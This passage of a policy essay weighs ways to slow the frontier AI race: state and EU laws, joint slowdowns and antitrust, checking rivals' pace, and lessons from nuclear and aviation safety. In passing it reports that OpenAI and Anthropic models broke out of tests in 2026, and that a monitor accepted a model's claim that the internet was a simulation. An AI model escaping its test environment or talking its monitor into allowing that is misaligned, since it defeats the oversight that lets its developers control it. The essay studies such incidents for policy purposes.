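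Banking also shows that supervisors can find problems without preventing a collapse. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the supervisors had found serious problems but not forced the bank to fix them quickly enough. An evaluator inside an AI company would need either a similar power to force fixes or a regulator with that power who reads the evaluator's reports.

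### What the laws require

Two American states and the European Union have laws on frontier AI.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main duties | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
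| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar, but with 72 hours to report an incident | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

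The American fines are too small to offset much competitive pressure. In the first Alder example, a four-week evaluation would have cost the company $40 million in sales, so a $1 million fine would hardly affect its decision. The European Union could fine a company with €40 billion in turnover as much as €1.2 billion. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026) reports that the European Commission can also evaluate models itself and restrict their sale.

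California's law requires a developer to keep the promises in its own framework, so a company is safer if its promises are few or vague. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework seemed to require. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were not required in that case and that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

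The law may also miss some of the models it is meant to cover. It defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. But Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer, including some that advanced the frontier. The European threshold for presuming that a model poses serious risks is ten times lower.

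Laws that focus on releases also deal poorly with accidents in testing. Both OpenAI and Anthropic had models break out of tests in 2026. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to formally investigate both companies as early as that month, but some lawyers think a research exemption protects the companies. California's definition of a critical incident covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt in those cases.

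The United States has no binding federal law on frontier AI. President Trump revoked his predecessor's rules on his first day in office, but on 2 June 2026 he signed an order setting up a voluntary review of frontier models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals in Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stricter state laws.

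- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require the government's approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

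Only the SAFE AI Act would directly address the speed of the race, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If models' time horizons keep doubling every four months, the tasks they can do will become about 23 times as long in that time. Bills also expire when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them in January 2027. Democrats will then control both houses, but a bill will normally still need Trump's signature.

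### Slowing down together

A developer can meet all these standards and still race as fast as they allow. In an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, employees of frontier developers have therefore called for a joint slowdown. Amodei uses the same phrase for a three-step plan. The first step is embedded evaluators, because companies need a way to check that their rivals keep an agreement. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

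Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones they had then. He now thinks an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also outlines a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, pace frontier development, and set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over building their successors.

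In Gan's main scenario, a common rule that delays the end of the takeoff by at most a year lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent to 47 per cent. The White House accord does not slow the race in his model, because each company still gains as much from speeding up. Audits that made safety research 25 per cent more productive would lower the risk to 63 per cent if companies kept to their old pace, but because the companies speed up, the risk would fall only to 66 per cent.

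Gan also finds that companies would slow down voluntarily if each published its discoveries about AI capability immediately, because none could then get ahead. He warns that in practice companies publish late and leave things out, and that foreign rivals can also read what they publish. Publication would also give careless developers everything that careful ones had discovered, so this policy would increase the danger from carelessness while reducing the danger from competition.

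AI companies that agree to slow down together may be breaking United States law. The Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that subscribers to AI chatbots sued the four companies on 18 September 2026. The subscribers claim that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had already asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI had said safety work need not wait for one.

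Public statements are weak evidence of a secret agreement, and American law generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for a new rule. But a private agreement to slow down would be legally risky even if its purpose was safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court held that the engineers could not justify a restraint on competition by claiming that competition itself was dangerous.

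Antitrust law gives companies more freedom to set safety standards together than to agree on prices. Gan thinks that antitrust policy should treat limits on research speed like safety standards, though he does not claim that an exemption from antitrust law would be harmless. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A law that sets the pace for every company would avoid the antitrust problem, because companies would be obeying the law instead of making an agreement with one another.

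### Checking that rivals have slowed down

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can keep to a common pace only if they detect cheating quickly. If companies agreed to go at half speed and one secretly went at full speed, it would gain a three-month lead if the cheating went unnoticed for six months, but only a one-week lead if embedded evaluators noticed within two weeks.

The companies also have to agree on what to measure. On 22 November, OpenAI published figures that companies usually keep secret, showing how well its models predict text after their first stage of training. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic before he resigned, calls this an act of good faith because no competitor had promised to do the same. He adds that the figures are only a rough guide to how much harm a model can do, and that each company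 may prefer the measure that suits its position.

A limit on one quantity can also shift the competition to another. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships, which are hard to hide, and the naval powers then competed in building cruisers. A cap on computing power might similarly lead developers to compete by improving their methods, which can also make models more capable but would be harder for inspectors to measure than chips.

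Some people doubt that the companies want to slow down. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, quote Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing at maximum speed for much longer. But they also quote Alex Bores, a New York legislator, who says technology companies have long said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite.

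### Agreement between countries

A national law would leave foreign rivals free to race. Curi and colleagues report that in September Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, ruled out a pause because he thought China would not pause. If Chinese developers are six months behind and continue at full speed while American developers slow to half speed, the Chinese would catch up in a year. They would take longer if they depend on American progress, for instance by training their models on the outputs of American ones.

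In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that China does not yet appear intent on racing to build superintelligence, and that the United States could provoke the race it fears. They think a race could end in defeat, war or the loss of human control over AI. They recommend that the United States improve AI safety, both alone and with other countries. Bessent's policy increases the danger if they are right about China. If they are wrong, American restraint could let China take the lead, though safety work that doesn't slow development would still be worthwhile.

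Verification is harder between countries than between companies, because governments are unlikely to let foreign evaluators into their most advanced laboratories. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is much harder to count than aircraft or missiles. Sharing warnings is a more modest measure. Amodei welcomes the White House's steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which could help even if both countries keep racing.

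### Preparing for failures nobody has foreseen

Engineers who can't list every possible failure add several layers of defence, leave a margin for error and decide in advance when to stop. Layers help even when nobody knows which one will fail. A sealed network would have prevented Anthropic's break-ins whether the model's strange belief or a contractor's mistake caused them. But layers fail together if they share a weakness, as when Anthropic's new monitor accepted the model's argument that the internet was a simulation.

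Safety margins can delay a developer by months. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when its time horizon reaches 100 hours, but the measurement could be too low by a factor of 2.3. A developer should then act when it measures 43 hours. If it tests only every three months, and horizons double every four, the true figure could grow by a factor of about 1.7 between tests. The developer should therefore act at about 26 hours, nearly eight months before the model becomes dangerous. Research on testing could shorten this delay by allowing more frequent tests and better measurements.

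Halts have a similar cost. Suppose one alarm in 20 is genuine, a two-week halt costs $200 million, and halting after a genuine alarm prevents $10 billion of harm on average. Halting after any given alarm then prevents an average of $500 million of harm, so the developer should stop. But if the developer would also lose $400 million of sales to a rival, the halt would cost $600 million, and the developer has a reason to ignore the alarm. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that a company may stop anyway, but a regulator that could halt every developer would remove that reason, because rivals would have to stop too.

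### How nuclear companies inspect one another

After the Three Mile Island accident, American reactor owners realised that another accident at any plant could threaten all of them. In December 1979 they created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). About every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies spends roughly two weeks at each plant and gives it a grade from 1 to 5. INPO doesn't publish the grades, but it shares them with the companies' chief executives, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance premium.

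A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and about one by the mid-1990s. Output also rose, from less than 60 per cent of the reactors' maximum to about 90 per cent in the early 2000s, so the owners did not have to choose between safety and production. INPO can't be credited with all of this improvement, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also tightened its rules after the accident, and no reactors stayed outside the system for comparison.

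INPO was most effective when the regulator backed it. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees describes how INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO's president then sent the owner's board a scathing assessment, and the company's top two executives soon left.

Neither body catches everything. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The corrosion had gone on for years. In 1977 a valve had stuck at the same reactor, foreshadowing the accident at Three Mile Island.

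A similar institute for AI would face the problem that developers guard their methods. INPO's founders mostly avoided this because their companies were local monopolies that lost little by sharing what they knew. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a presidential commission recommended that offshore drilling have a body like INPO, independent of the industry's lobbyists. The oil companies instead created a safety centre inside their main trade association. The leading AI developers also have a joint organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, but it doesn't inspect or grade its members.

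Still, this kind of supervision can work under competition. Starting in the late 1990s, utilities sold about half of America's reactors to companies that competed to sell electricity. Catherine Hausman found in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) that safety at these reactors did not get worse, and improved on some measures.

### Confidential reports in aviation

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Its crew had misunderstood what an approach clearance allowed them to do. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake near the same place and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's.

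The FAA started a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to an agency that could suspend their licences. NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. It removes the names before sharing anything. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA has received more than two million reports.

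The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a joint government and industry group that uses safety data to choose precautions, estimates that the risk of death on American commercial flights fell by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008. Better aircraft and cockpit warnings also contributed, so nobody knows how much of the fall came from voluntary reports. The reports also can't show how common a problem is, because many people never send one.

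A report helps only if somebody acts on it. In November 2018, after the first Boeing 737 MAX crash and four months before the second, an American captain complained through NASA's reporting system that the aircraft's manual was inadequate and "almost criminally insufficient".

AI developers need something similar, because they use the same contractors and make the same mistakes. If Anthropic had noticed its January break-in at once and told the other developers, Google might have checked its own connections before Gemini's break-ins in May. A confidential system would also let staff report problems that their managers would prefer to keep quiet.

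### Backing a careful developer

Some people who worry about AI conclude that they should join or fund the most careful developer. Amodei calls Anthropic's version of this argument the "Race to the Top". A careful company can publish safety methods for others to use, and it attracts good staff, which pushes rivals to copy its practices. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. He thinks this works best for a leading company, but admits that leading also speeds up the field.

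An invented example shows what the argument depends on. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent if a careful company stays out. If it enters and wins, the risk is 8 per cent. If it enters and a rival wins, the risk is 26 per cent, because the extra competition has made the rival hurry. If the careful company wins with probability p, entering lowers the risk when

8p + 26(1 − p) < 20,

which simplifies to p > 1/3. The company therefore has to win more than a third of the time. If it were one of four equally strong companies, it would win a quarter of the time, and entering would raise the risk to 21.5 per cent.

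The answer changes a lot with the assumptions.

| Change to the example | How often the careful company must win |
|---|---|
| No change | More than 33% of the time |
| Rivals copy its precautions, so the risk if one of them wins is only 22% | More than 14% |
| Rivals hurry more, so the risk if one of them wins is 32% | More than 50% |
| The race makes the careful company less careful, so the risk if it wins is 14% | More than 50% |
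| Most faults are unknown, so its care lowers the risk only to 18% | More than 75% |

Amodei argues that rivals copy good practices. Zarkesh thinks Anthropic's other effects are larger. In his letter, dated 26 November 2026 and updated on 1 December, he argues that Anthropic has sped up the race by advancing the frontier and by pressuring OpenAI and Google to focus on recursive self-improvement. In his view, it has also helped Chinese developers, which train their models on Claude's outputs.

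He also thinks the wish to stay ahead has made Anthropic less careful, and cites its decision to drop the commitment to pause. By his account, the company first doubted whether it should work on AI capabilities, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and finally came to see faster progress as desirable. He adds that Anthropic can justify racing only while it distrusts its competitors, which gives it a reason to keep thinking badly of them and makes it harder for the companies to coordinate their pace.

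Zarkesh worked at Anthropic and credits it with costly precautions, which makes his criticism more persuasive. These include delaying its next large training run, which Lotz (2026) also reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. But Zarkesh can't observe how fast OpenAI and Google would have moved without Anthropic, and Amodei can't prove how careful they would have been. Faisal (2026) reports in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* that Zarkesh wants Amodei and Altman to talk directly, and that Anthropic declined to comment on the letter.

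Economic models differ on whether adding a competitor raises the risk. In Gan's main scenario, the risk is 53 per cent with two laboratories, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four. Polborn (2025) finds in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* that two competitors can be the most dangerous number, because when there are more, each developer gains less from a small advantage. In his formula, this holds when a developer values winning less than avoiding catastrophe.

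But in Polborn's model, the least restricted system alone determines the risk, so an entrant that is stricter than its rivals loses ground without making anyone safer. In equilibrium, every developer therefore chooses the same restrictions, and the preferences of the most reckless one determine how strict they can be. To reduce the risk, a careful company would have to change its rivals' preferences or the rules they face.

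Several founders can also each believe that theirs is the careful company. OpenAI's founders wanted an alternative to Google, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build a safer one. Each decision may have looked reasonable, but together they added competitors to the race. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everybody does their job properly. Anyone who thinks no developer yet knows how to control a much more capable model will see little benefit in choosing who builds it.

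The case for supporting Anthropic now is stronger than the case for founding another company like it. Anthropic is already at the frontier, and withdrawing would not undo the acceleration it may have caused. A donor or employee could also support its safety research, or its campaign for a law on pacing, without helping it build more capable models.

### Which measures suit which explanation

The table gives rough judgements, based on the evidence above.

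| Measure | If carelessness is the main cause | If competition is | If ignorance is | If the diagnosis is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential incident reporting | Helps | Helps a little | Helps a lot | Helps under all three |
| Audits by people the developer doesn't choose | Helps a lot | Helps if rivals face the same audits | Helps a little | Helps under all three |
| Layered defences and safety margins, required of everyone | Helps | Helps, because no rival gains by omitting them | Helps a lot | Helps under all three |
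| A regulator's power to halt every developer | Helps | Helps a lot | Helps if there is a warning | Helps under all three, but false alarms are costly |
| Disclosure laws | Help | Help a little | Help a little | Little harm |
| Liability with compulsory insurance | Helps, up to what insurers can pay | Helps a little | Hardly helps | Some harm if companies stop investigating faults |
| A common limit on speed | Hardly helps | Helps a lot | Helps if researchers use the time well | Harm if careless developers cheat and take the lead |
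| Publishing discoveries about AI capability | Does harm | Could help a lot | Mixed | Does harm |
| Backing a careful developer | Helps if it wins often enough | May do harm by adding to the race | Hardly helps | Does harm |
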